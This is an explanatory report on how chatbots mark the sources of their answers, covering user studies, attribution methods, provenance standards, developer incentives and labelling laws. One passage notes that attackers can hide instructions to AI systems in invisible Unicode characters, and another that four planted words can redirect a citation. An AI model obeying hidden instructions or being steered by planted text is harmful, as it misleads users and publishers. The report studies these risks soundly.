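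PaperTrail changed people's ratings but apparently not their actions, whereas the red and green figures in the car experiment did the reverse. One likely reason is that doubts took more effort to act on in the PaperTrail study. Searching again for a car's cargo space takes seconds, but correcting a summary of four technical papers may mean reading them.

### Citation layouts and click rates

The layout of an interface affects how often people look at its sources. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to use a chatbot to research a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. One group saw no sources, while the others saw each source's title, website and a snippet of text in one of four layouts.

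| Layout | Where the details appear | Hovers per person | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 3.8 | 0.85 (highest) |
| Hover card | In a box when the user points at a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 (lowest) |
| Footer | In a full list below the answer | 26.7 | In between |
| Sidebar | Beside the text that cites the source | 24.0 | In between |

The footer and sidebar fill much more of the screen with source details, so many of the hovers may have been accidental. Clicks are a clearer sign of interest, and in every layout they averaged less than one per person over a session of at least four questions. The hover card had the fewest clicks, perhaps because its preview already told people what they wanted to know. If the snippet contains the sentence that supports the answer, reading it could be as good a check as opening the page.

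When answers had few citations, people with the footer or sidebar reported learning less than those with no sources. This gap shrank as citations increased and, by He and Liu's estimates, disappeared at around 25 citations. People with the sidebar also agreed more with claims about the topic, but this is weak evidence that the layout itself made answers more persuasive. The result only just reached significance, and the analysis tested 72 effects of layout, of which three or four would be expected to reach significance by chance.

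In a second experiment in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote essays that had to cite at least four sources. As the number of citations in the chatbot's answers rose, people with the sidebar scored higher than the others for critical thinking and combining evidence, according to an automated assessment. The hover card was better suited to quick checks during the task. Participants had watched a training video about the sources and were required to cite some, so the sidebar's advantage may not extend to someone with a quick question, such as one about opening hours.

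Click rates depend heavily on the situation. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, people opened a source on 26 percent of the questions that had sources. In a smaller, earlier study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher, and they checked sources in 64 percent of the cases where ChatGPT provided them. In all these studies, people knew that researchers were recording them. Clicking is probably less common in ordinary use, which none of the studies measured. He and Liu cite research on real-world use in which people often failed to inspect sources meaningfully.

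### Why colour raised trust in one study and lowered it in another

In Li and Aral's survey of Google's AI answers, highlighting lowered trust. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that it raised trust in two experiments with a total of 208 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer with deliberate mistakes and a source text they were told to treat as accurate. In the first experiment, the question was about Beyoncé's films, and about half of the answer was wrong. People rated the plain answer first and then the same answer with six kinds of marking. Most of these used a scale from red to green to show how well each word or phrase agreed with the source.

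Colouring every phrase raised average trust from 2.63 to 3.31 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second, which used questions about medicine and human resources. People also liked this design best. They found answers significantly easier to check with this design in the first experiment, but not in the second.

Much of the conflict may come from the wording of the questions. Li and Aral asked about the answer itself, including whether it was accurate and believable, while Do and colleagues asked how much people trusted "the AI system that generated the response". Both results could be right, because a red mark on a false phrase gives people reason to believe the answer less but to think better of the system for flagging its own mistake.

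The tasks differed too. The IBM employees had the source text and could see that the red phrases were wrong. They also saw the plain version first and then every marked design, so they knew the researchers were comparing designs and may have favoured the marked versions for that reason. In Li and Aral's survey, each person saw only one style of presentation and had no reference text.

The colours also had different meanings. For the IBM employees, red meant that a phrase conflicted with a text they could rely on, so they could treat it as wrong. Li and Aral used orange for claims that people dispute online, which gives readers a reason for doubt but no way to resolve it. Neither study tested both meanings on the same answer, so it is unknown how much this difference matters.

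The share of text with colour explains much less. When Do and colleagues coloured only the doubtful phrases, trust averaged 3.22 and 3.38 in the two experiments, slightly lower than when they coloured every phrase but still higher than for the plain answer. Similarly, Li and Aral found that people trusted answers less with orange alone than with green and orange, so green may soften the effect of a warning colour.

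In Do and colleagues' experiments, people who had rated the plain answer as inaccurate trusted the AI more after seeing the marks, while those who had rated it as accurate trusted it less. If most of Li and Aral's readers began by believing Google's answers, this could explain why highlighting lowered their trust. However, only 17 people in Do and colleagues' first experiment and 13 in their second had rated the answer as accurate. Regression to the mean could also account for part of the pattern, since people who happen to give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a less extreme one next time. A control group that rated the plain answer twice would show how much of the change was due to this.

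Source marks can raise trust while making answers harder to check. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the first experiment, also reported ratings for two kinds of source mark. Reference numbers raised trust to 3.40, and highlighting the parts of the source behind the answer raised it to 3.23. But participants said that either kind made the answer harder to check, with ratings for ease falling from 4.29 to 3.81. Some felt overwhelmed and distracted by the marks.

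A developer who aimed only for trust might hide doubtful text. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), a study of 148 people, found that hiding content that was probably less factual led to higher trust than the other strategies tested, with no loss of perceived quality. Hiding meant either removing the content or replacing it with ambiguous statements (*LLM Explainability*, a page on Do's website). Removing a false sentence helps the reader. But if a chatbot replaced "The museum does not open on Tuesdays" with "The museum closes on some weekdays", the visitor might trust the answer more and still not know when to go.

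### The missing test of origin colours

None of these experiments used separate colours for what the model knew from training, what it retrieved and what the user had told it. The colours in the car-search experiment showed confidence. Those in Do and colleagues' and Li and Aral's studies showed support from a supplied text or from the web, and PaperTrail's showed which claims an answer had included. In the museum answer, colours for confidence or support could mark the sentences about the closing day and the convent in the same green, even though those sentences came from different sources.

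In *HoT*, the nearest thing to a test of origin colours, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to add tags connecting facts in an answer to facts in the user's question, and displayed the tagged text as highlights. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise correct answers faster and more accurately, but tended to convince them that wrong answers were right. A model can repeat the user's facts correctly and still reason badly from them, and the highlights may draw attention to the correct facts. The tags are also a form of source report, since the model generates them itself.

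Colours for all three origins could mislead people in a similar way. A colour for retrieved text might make readers accept a sentence even if the model had misread the page, and a colour for model knowledge might make them dismiss a correct fact about the convent. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to plain text, confidence colours or origin colours, include right and wrong statements from each origin, and record which statements people checked and which they acted on.

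Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that origin colours reduced agreement with wrong answers as much as links did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. If each person made one decision, the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect would be

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.782 × 0.218 + 0.682 × 0.318) / 0.10² ≈ 304

The researchers would also have to choose how accurate to make the labels. They could use perfect labels to test whether information about origin helps readers at all, or labels with realistic errors to test whether a product that developers could build today would help.

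## How a chat interface could mark its sources today

The methods for marking sources differ in what they can establish about a sentence and in who is able to run them.

| Method | What it marks | Access needed | Added cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline citations | Support, though readers may take it for origin | The documents and ordinary text output | Very low | A link to a page that does not support the sentence |
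| Google's coloured check | Support | The finished answer and a search engine | Searches for each answer | Green on a mistake that several websites repeat |
| OLMoTrace | Wording shared with the training data | All the training data | About 4.5 seconds per answer and a 32-terabyte index | A match with an unrelated document |
| ContextCite | Origin within the context | Probabilities of a given text | About 32 times the computation of the answer | Low scores for pages that duplicate each other |
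| Probe | Origin in the context or in training | Hidden states | Almost none per answer | A doubtful label when either source would have been enough |
| Source report | Origin | Ordinary text output | One more line | Credit for a page that merely agrees |
| Token-probability colours | Confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none | Green on a confident mistake |
| HaLLMark and similar logs | Authorship | A record of typing and pasting | Almost none | AI text that someone retypes counts as human |

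Most developers who build on a commercial model lack the access that OLMoTrace, ContextCite and probes need, and source reports are often wrong. But developers need only the pages and the answer to test whether the pages support it, so a scheme they could build now would mainly mark support.

### Building the marks in five steps

**Software tags the context** before the model writes anything, giving each item an ID and a type, such as user message, uploaded file, saved memory, web page or developer instruction. Text that the user pastes in needs its own type, because an email from the museum is not the user's own claim. *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content* (2026) proposes a fuller record, with the prompt, the model, its confidence, any later editors and a digital signature. However, each record covers a whole piece of content, so all the sentences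 in the museum answer would share one record.

**Software can copy the quotations.** *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes FullCite, which prevents misquotation as the model writes. A program tracks whether the model is producing a claim, a document ID or a quotation, and within a quotation it allows only tokens that continue the document's exact text. Without this restriction, models often write quotations that differ from the source by a few tokens. A developer who cannot control the model's choice of tokens can search the source page for each quotation afterwards, and remove the quotation marks if the quoted words are not there.

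**Match what the user said.** *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) includes a few lines of code that compare a quotation with a passage:

similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of characters in the matching stretches, and T is the total number of characters in both texts. The code counts a score of 0.8 or more as an exact quotation and 0.5 to 0.8 as a paraphrase. If the user wrote "I'll be in Harnwick on Tuesday", the answer's "You will be in Harnwick on Tuesday" scores 58/64, or 0.91.

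The code needs two changes for this purpose. It compares a quotation with a whole passage, so an exact 30-character quotation from a 400-character passage scores only 60/430, or 0.14. Chat software should compare single sentences instead. The formula also doesn't account for meaning, so "The museum does open on Tuesdays" and "The museum does not open on Tuesdays" score 0.94. The software should also require negations, names, dates and numbers to match. Claims about the world still need the next step, because a page may contradict the user.

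**Software can test the remaining sentences for support.** It splits them into separate claims, finds the most relevant passages for each, and uses a second model to check whether a passage states the claim. For this check, *VeriCite* (2025) uses a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to detect whether one text implies another. VeriCite drafts an answer, selects supporting evidence and then rewrites the answer. This improved citations, and the answers were about as correct as those of the strongest earlier methods.

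The second model should be told to look for a passage that states the claim, rather than only check that the source doesn't contradict it. In a control test in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of models with a reference text accepted all 300 correct claims but also 42 of 300 corrupted ones. The corrupted claims contained additions that the reference did not mention, so a check for consistency found no conflict. The convent sentence would pass such a check against the opening-hours page, which mentions no convent.

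*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations and found that the share of bad citations they caught was 16 to 63 percentage points lower in close cases than in easy ones. The models tended to accept a source on the right topic even if it did not support the specific point. With stricter instructions, they caught more bad citations, but their false alarm rate rose by 1 to 25 percentage points.

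If no single source supports a claim, the software can test whether the page and the user's message support it together, and have the second model name any missing assumption. The sentence about Wednesday would get its mark this way. This step is probably the least reliable part of the scheme, because the model has to judge what counts as a reasonable inference.

**The interface could label the remaining factual claims "no source found".** This label describes the result of a search, so it can be accurate wherever the claim came from. The label "model knowledge" would describe the claim's origin, and it could make an invented claim look like something the model had learned. Greetings and other sentences that make no factual claim need no label.

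*Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought for tools that help people judge information, gives a rough estimate of the cost of checking. It assumes five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence, which it calls probably excessive. An hour's reading of 600 sentences would then take 3 million tokens and cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. At the lowest of these prices, checking an answer with six claims would cost about one cent, or a fifth of a cent with one call per claim.

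### The museum answer with its marks

Suppose the search returned the museum's page and a bus timetable but not the local history page, and that the answer has a fifth sentence: "Admission is £6, and the number 12 bus stops outside." The software stores a record for each claim, with its position in the answer counted in characters. These are the last three:

```
{"start": 107, "end": 148, "status": "inferred",
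 "evidence": ["message-1", "page-1"],
 "assumption": "The museum opens on Wednesdays."}

{"start": 149, "end": 164, "status": "page",
 "evidence": ["page-1"], "passage": "Adults £6"}

{"start": 170, "end": 202, "status": "page",
 "evidence": ["page-2"], "passage": "Route 12: Museum entrance"}
```

With short labels, the reader would see:

> You will be in Harnwick on Tuesday (you said). The museum is closed on Tuesdays (museum page). The building was once a convent (no source found). Wednesday would be a better day to visit (inferred). Admission is £6 (museum page), and the number 12 bus stops outside (bus timetable).

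The last sentence needs two records because neither page supports all of it. If the interface checked the whole sentence against each page, both checks would fail, and the user would see "no source found" on two well-supported facts. Selecting "inferred" would show the user's date, the line about Tuesdays and the assumption about Wednesday, which the user could then check on the museum's page.

### False marks and missing marks

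How much a mark should change a reader's mind depends on how often the check is wrong in each direction. Suppose the retrieved pages support 80 percent of the claims in an answer. If the check accepts a share s of the supported claims and a share u of the unsupported ones, the chance that a claim with a page label really has support is

q = 0.8s / (0.8s + 0.2u)

The table compares the error rates from *JuryProbe*'s control test with those of an imaginary weaker check.

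| Check | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Chance of support with a page label | Chance of support with "no source found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JuryProbe* rates | 100% | 14% | 97% | 0% |
| Weaker check | 90% | 50% | 88% | 44% |

Without any marks, the reader should put the chance that a claim is supported at 80 percent. A page label from the weaker check raises that to only 88 percent, and the check's "no source found" label would be wrong almost half the time. Outdated pages make a page label even less useful. If one museum page in twenty is out of date, a claim with a 97 percent chance of support has about a 92 percent chance of being both supported and current.

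A false page label usually does more harm than a missing one. Imagine a reader who checks only claims without a page label. A missing label costs this reader the time for a check, c, while a false one may cost the loss from acting on a mistake, L. The label is worth showing only if

(1 − q) × L < c

If looking up the opening hours takes two minutes and a wasted trip takes two hours, q must be above 98.3 percent, so even a 97 percent chance of support is too low. For the convent, where a mistake might cause five minutes of embarrassment, 60 percent would be enough. The formula overstates the danger somewhat, because many unsupported claims are true, but it still gives developers a reason to use a stricter check for dates, prices and doses than for background facts. Showing the supporting line next to the label would also help, since readers could check it in seconds.

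### Colours, categories and timing

An interface that relied on colour alone would fail the web's main accessibility standard. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.1 Use of Color (Level A)* explains that colour must not be the only visual means of conveying information, because some people see colours differently or use monochrome screens. A strong difference in lightness can count as a second cue. But if users must recognise a particular colour, such as green for valid and red for invalid, the designer must add another indicator, however strong the contrast. The short labels in the museum answer meet this requirement, and different styles of underlining could do so in less space. People who use screen readers need the same information in the page's code, and other criteria in the standard cover that need.

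Too many colours can make an answer hard to read. The interface in *LLMartini* (2025) combines answers from several models and gives each model a colour, with a legend at the bottom. It merges passages on which models agree and leaves them uncoloured, to reduce clutter and to show that they are reliable. Using plain text to signal reliability would be risky for source marks, because plain text in Google's coloured check could mean that Google had not been able to check a statement. Four labels are probably close to the limit for a short answer. A developer who wanted fewer could most easily hide "you said" until the reader asks for it, except where the answer repeats a user's claim about the world.

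The interface should always show "No source found". Experiments show that most people rarely open sources, so few would see a warning behind a button. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) makes a related criticism of ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM, whose citations give access to the sources but do not show which parts of a summary are likely to be wrong. Supporting passages and assumptions can stay hidden until the user clicks. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe PaperTrail, an interface that greys out the rest of the answer, apart from the supporting evidence, when the user selects a claim.

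Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, but software can check a claim only once the claim is complete. The interface could mark each new sentence "not yet checked" and replace this with a label when the check finishes, while the model keeps writing. It should not show a page label before the check and withdraw it later, because the reader may already have acted on it. A system that rewrites the answer after checking, as *VeriCite* does, would have to delay the text or change it after displaying it.

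### What happens when someone copies the answer

Most colours, links and pop-up passages disappear when the user pastes the answer into a plain-text message. The simplest remedy is a copy button that includes the labels as words, so that a friend who receives the itinerary also sees "no source found" after the convent. The user can still delete the labels, and anyone who selects the text by hand may not copy them.

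The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. In February, C2PA (2026) announced that the standard now covers plain text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, from Encypher, a company that sells related services, lists three methods. A web page can contain or link to the manifest in its code, and source code or a structured document can include it in a comment block. For ordinary text, software converts the manifest into invisible characters and adds them to the end of the text.

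The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally specify a particular form of the preceding character, such as a vertical slash in ≠. There are 256 of them, so each can represent one byte of the manifest. They can survive copying and pasting, but they come at the end of the text, so someone who copies only the first three sentences of the museum answer loses them. The manifest also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the visible text, so changing a single word makes the check fail. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method, the standard recommends the method only where no other is feasible.

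The method also violates the rules for variation selectors in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character (Constable and Hadley, *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, 2026). Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed that software display misplaced selectors as missing characters, because attackers can use them to hide instructions to AI systems. A manifest of 1,000 bytes would then appear as roughly 1,000 small boxes after the answer. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists new requirements for these characters, so developers cannot count on them staying invisible.

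Even an intact manifest might not contain the source labels. Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) allows a manifest to refer to a range of text, and gives "AI assistant edited content" as an example. A developer could use such ranges for source labels, but the specification defines them for structured files such as Word documents and PDFs, and it is unclear how they would work in plain text. The signature shows who signed the manifest and whether the text has changed since, but not whether a label such as "museum page" is correct. A missing manifest means little, because screenshots and most uploads remove it (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

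### Borrowing the notation for damaged inscriptions

Marks made of ordinary characters survive copying without hidden code. *Leiden Conventions for LLM Output*, a 2026 article, suggests borrowing a notation that classical scholars agreed on in 1931 for publishing damaged inscriptions. The article matches each sign to a kind of AI text:

| Sign | In an inscription | In a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
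| Plain letters | Legible on the stone | Copied word for word from a source |
| Square brackets | Restored by the editor | Inferred from context |
| Dots under letters | Uncertain reading | Low confidence |
| Dashes | Gap in the stone | No information |
| Double brackets | Erased in antiquity | Removed or filtered |

The scheme has no sign for an accurate paraphrase, though most sourced sentences in a chatbot's answer are accurate paraphrases. If the museum's page reads "Closed on Tuesdays", a sentence that paraphrases it is neither a copy nor much of an inference. The signs also mix origin with confidence, so an uncertain inference would need both brackets and dots.

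A more basic difference is that an editor knows which letters are restorations, while a language model keeps no record of what it has filled in. Software would therefore have to assign the signs using the same checks as for any other label. The dash may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it lets a chatbot leave the admission price blank when it finds none.

### Tracing a claim beyond the cited page

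A page label identifies only the immediate source. If the search had found the local history page, the convent sentence would have a source, but the reader would not know where that page got the story. Forethought proposes a system that would trace claims further back. It would break documents into single claims, follow their citations, infer likely sources where a document cites none, and score the reliability of each source. A public database would store the results so that readers would not have to repeat the search.

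For the convent, such a system might find that three websites copied one guidebook, which cited a parish record. Checking only whether each website supports the claim would count three sources instead of one. The system could also detect circular citations, such as a guidebook and a website that rely on each other.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that errors could accumulate as models build on each other's results. If a model identified each link correctly 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, a chain of four links would be entirely right only about 81 percent of the time. The design would be most useful at a large scale, which makes it hard to start. A small town's history page may never attract enough readers to justify the cost. Forethought suggests treating unsourced AI output as a weak source. If a chatbot had written the history page without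 citing anything, the convent story would gain little credibility from appearing there.

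## Why developers adopt some source marks and not others

Developers seem to have better reasons to show a link than to admit that a sentence has no source. Google has kept adding links to its AI answers, but its coloured check has disappeared from its help page, even though checking every claim in a short answer for support can cost as little as a cent.

### What users vote for

AI companies compare models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and they train models on the same kind of judgement. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected such judgements for chatbots that search the web. Visitors to a public site typed a question, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and voted for one. They cast 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks in the spring of 2025.

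To find out what voters liked, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β × d)

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, and d is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, on a normalised scale. The function σ converts the sum into a probability. A positive β means answers with more of the feature tend to win. The last column of the table applies the formula to two equally strong models, one of which is one unit ahead on that scale.

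| Feature of the answer | β | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 | 57% |
| Claims with a contradicting citation | Not significant | |

For the last three rows, a language model read the pages cited in about 800 conversations and classified each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as many extra votes as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between the two.

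The votes are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, and the researchers call their analysis purely correlational. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and length had the largest coefficient, so a preference for long answers may explain part of both effects. Answers with more citations may also be better researched. The researchers compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hiding the links so they wouldn't bias the votes. The two versions did about equally well overall, with 143 votes to 156 and 245 ties, but voters still preferred the version with search on factual questions. Their apparent preference for links is therefore probably partly a preference for the information the search found.

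The models users liked best did not cite the most sources. The top three each won more than 60 percent of their contests on average, and all were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They cited fewer sources than comparable models because they discarded irrelevant pages. A developer therefore gains more from improving answers than from padding them with links, though the padding would not lose votes. Li and Aral's randomised survey, which can show cause and effect, also found that links raise trust only slightly.

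Voters also preferred some kinds of sources to others. Answers that cited community sites such as Substack (β = 0.061) or social media (β = 0.057) tended to get more votes, while those that cited Wikipedia tended to get fewer (β = −0.071). After examining rejected answers that cited Wikipedia, the researchers suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events.

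### Links and warnings

Adding a link takes the developer almost no extra work, because the search has already returned the page. The link makes the answer look better researched, and few users click it, so it rarely takes them away from the chatbot. A warning on a single sentence requires a separate check, and users who see it learn that the product may have failed.

Suppose one in five claims without a source is false, and one in ten users who read a false claim finds out. Without a warning, one such claim in fifty hurts the developer's reputation. With a warning, all fifty look doubtful, including the forty that are true. Undiscovered mistakes harm the user but not the developer's reputation, so the developer has little reason to count them. This is an inference from how people react in experiments, but it would explain why chatbots tend to use one general notice that AI can make mistakes.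 That notice is also never wrong, whereas a journalist could test a hundred "no source found" labels and publish the error rate.

*Google Search*, an assessment of Google's AI answers for children by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, illustrates the result. In May and June 2026, testers using accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old ran more than 2,600 queries and analysed over 2,100 citations. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode cited sources inline but presented right and wrong answers with the same confidence. They also presented forums and social posts as equal in authority to medical institutions. Both sometimes recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. Google has since changed some responses, but Common Sense Media did not verify the changes before publication.

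Warnings can also benefit developers by increasing users' trust. In Do and colleagues' experiments, IBM employees trusted the AI more when it flagged its own false phrases. But they had a text that proved those phrases wrong, which users of an ordinary chatbot would lack.

### Customers who pay for checkable answers

A lawyer who files an invented case will learn of the error from the judge, whereas a day tripper may never find out that a chatbot was wrong about a convent. In the 2023 case that led Simon Willison to propose warnings, the court fined the lawyers $5,000. As with the museum's opening hours, a lawyer who needs $25 worth of time to confirm that a case exists and supports the point should skip the check only if the citation has more than a 99.5 percent chance of holding up. Counting the damage to the lawyer's reputation would raise that threshold, and it is higher still for a doctor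 looking up a dose. Such customers have to check everything that matters, however it is labeled, so they have good reason to pay for a faster way to check, such as a display of the exact passage beside the claim.

Developers have a commercial reason to adopt some source marks. When Anthropic launched its citation feature in January 2025, it quoted two business customers. Thomson Reuters, which sells an AI assistant for lawyers, said it had first built its own citations and found them hard to maintain. Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, reported that invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10 percent to zero. Because these testimonials come from a seller's announcement, they are better evidence of demand than of accuracy.

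Demand from professionals does not guarantee that the citations are good. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both companies had advertised that their tools avoided or greatly reduced invented citations. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, meaning that they gave a false answer or cited a real source that did not support it. A lawyer can see at once that a link works but has to read the case to see whether it supports the claim, so sellers compete first on providing working links.

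The cost of checking also affects the two markets differently. A cent per answer is trivial compared with a lawyer's hourly rate. But Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a post on the company's blog, reports that more than 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month. If each of them read one six-claim answer a day, checking every claim would cost $750 million a month at a cent per answer, or $150 million with a single model call per claim. Google could reduce this by storing the results for common questions, but detailed marks are still likely to appear first in paid products.

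### Publishers and the return of the link

Readers want source marks to help them judge whether a sentence is true, while publishers such as museums and newspapers want credit and visitors. Some publishers have made credit and links part of their contracts. When the German publisher Axel Springer licensed its articles to OpenAI in December 2023, the companies announced that ChatGPT's answers would include attribution and links to the full articles. The Tow Center's 2025 audit found that such contracts do not ensure the links are accurate.

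Google's recent changes closely follow the publishers' interest. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025) reports that Google added inline links to AI Mode in December 2025, along with short statements of why a link might be worth opening. Google announced five more changes in May. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, lists them:

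- suggestions for further reading at the end of many answers
- labels on links to news sites the user subscribes to
- previews of opinions from forums and social media, with the name of the author or community
- more links directly beside the relevant text
- a preview of the website when a user on a computer points at a link

All five help people find websites, but none shows whether a page supports the sentence beside it. In one example from Budaraju, a vice president at Google, a user plans a bicycle trip in California, and a link to a touring guide appears next to the point about terrain. Budaraju describes such links as a way to dig deeper. The guide may be the source of the statement or just a good page on the same topic, as with the links behind Gemini's Sources button.

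The previews reflect the same priority. They show details such as the site's name or the page's title, and Budaraju explains that people hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads. A preview that included the supporting sentence would be more useful for checking claims. But it might also remove the reason to visit the site, since the layout that showed a snippet in a pop-up box got the fewest clicks in He and Liu's experiment. Google says people in its early tests were significantly more likely to click links labelled as their subscriptions, although its post gives no figures.

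The forum previews also match what voters in the Search Arena preferred. But they resemble what Common Sense Media criticised, because a named hobbyist who is an excellent source on photographing the northern lights can be a poor one on medicine. Names at least show readers that they are reading one person's opinion.

Competition regulators add to the pressure. In its post for website owners, Google says it has been engaging with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. It also announces a control that lets owners keep their pages out of AI answers, which it will test first with some British sites. Google promises that opting out will not affect a site's ranking in ordinary search results, but the site loses any visits from AI answers. Owners cannot allow Google to use a page on condition that the answer credits it properly. Google will also report how often a site's pages appear in AI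 answers and in which countries, though appearances are a weaker measure than visits for publishers that depend on advertising or subscriptions.

Some publishers and authors want credit even when it brings them no visitors. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay by Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan for Creative Commons, which publishes widely used free licences, argues that the way AI works does not make missing credit inevitable. This is partly because many chatbots now retrieve documents and can link claims to them. The essay cites Pleias, a small developer whose models answer only from retrieved sources and write a supporting quotation for each claim, though the models can misquote.

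Hardinges and Bejan cite a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30 percent of answers from leading search-enabled models gave no attribution. Some of those answers may not have drawn on any particular page, since a model with a search tool does not always use it. The figure therefore measures how often readers get no source, and only indirectly how often publishers are denied credit they have earned. Creative Commons recommends giving the title, author, source and licence, and even a good link usually omits some of these.

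Paying publishers for each citation would change the incentives again. It would then matter which page the model had really used, because citing a different page with the same information would send the money to the wrong publisher. Publishers would also have a motive to exploit Khan and Bhuyan's finding that four planted words could move a citation from one page to another. This is speculation, but citations that are good enough for readers may not be good enough for deciding which publisher to pay.

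### Ratings of news sites

A link can be accurate without showing the reader that its source is partisan. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on US elections and published the results in *Politico* in September 2026. The prompts involved twelve partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2 percent) cited at least one of these sites. The chatbots told the reader that a cited site was partisan in only one of those 81 answers. In 13 answers, one of these sites was the only source named in the text.

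The rates ranged from 70.8 percent for ChatGPT to 29.2 percent for Grok. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, these figures represent 17 and 7 answers out of 24, so small differences between chatbots mean little. NewsGuard chose the sites in advance, and the audit did not measure how often ordinary questions about an election lead to them. The left-leaning sites appeared about three times as often as the right-leaning ones, which NewsGuard attributes partly to the left-leaning sites publishing more.

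NewsGuard profits if people worry about the problem its audit measured, because it sells a remedy. Since May 2026, its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, has displayed its ratings beside news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Novaknown notes that NewsGuard's own analysts conducted the audit. The basic finding is still easy to check, because anyone can read an answer and see whether it mentions who owns a site.

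The extension shows the publisher's record, which a citation lacks, but it does not test whether the cited article supports the sentence. Users can get source marks without the developer's help, since an extension can read the links on the page and add its own labels. Chatbot companies have an obvious reason to leave this labeling to others, because anyone who labels a political site as unreliable will be accused of bias by its supporters. That they act for this reason is an inference, and they could avoid most of the difficulty by stating only who owns the site. In Alaska, for example, local reporters had already identified the political groups behind two of these publications.

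### Copyright and traces of training data

Marking text that comes from the training data creates a legal risk for developers that linking to retrieved pages mostly does not. The mark may reveal that a developer copied a work when the owner could not otherwise prove it. A link reveals little, because a publisher can usually tell from its own server records that a chatbot has fetched a page.

Court filings show how valuable such matches are. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles, which it had to produce itself by prompting the model. If ChatGPT had included a tool like OLMoTrace, any user could have looked for more examples and seen the matching documents. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that such copying was a rare bug that it was working to eliminate, and accused the newspaper of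 manipulating its prompts. Its stated remedy did not include marking copied text for users.

The rest is inference. Liability may give developers reasons both to trace copied text and to keep the results private. Tracing can limit a developer's liability by finding copied passages before users see them, or by showing users the licence they need to comply with, as GitHub Copilot's code references do. But a developer can get most of the first benefit by running the search privately, as OLMoTrace's lead developer suggested, and blocking any long match. Blocking also denies the copyright owner the evidence for a complaint that a highlighted passage and its source would provide.

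Private records also carry some legal risk. In May 2025, the magistrate judge in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to preserve records of ChatGPT's output that it would otherwise have deleted. A court could presumably order a company to preserve a log of training-data matches as well. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to create one, even if the log would help show that an answer was original.

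The incentives are different for Ai2, which already publishes its training data and gains attention from a tool that only an open developer can fully offer. European law also requires some openness from other developers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mentions an official template in which developers of general-purpose models summarise the content they used for training. Such a summary describes the data for a whole model, so it might list a large collection of web pages, but it would not connect a particular sentence in a chatbot's answer to any of them.

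### What labelling laws require

The largest developers have to follow laws on marking AI output, whatever their users prefer. The laws in the European Union, China and California deal mainly with authorship, meaning whether a machine produced the content.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover text? | Yes | Yes | Not in the rules that took effect in August 2026 |
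| What needs a mark? | AI output, with a hidden mark; some published text, with a visible label | AI output, with a visible label and hidden data in files | AI images, video and audio |
| In force since | 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December for hidden marks on older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, amended on 30 September |
| Source of each passage? | No | No | No |

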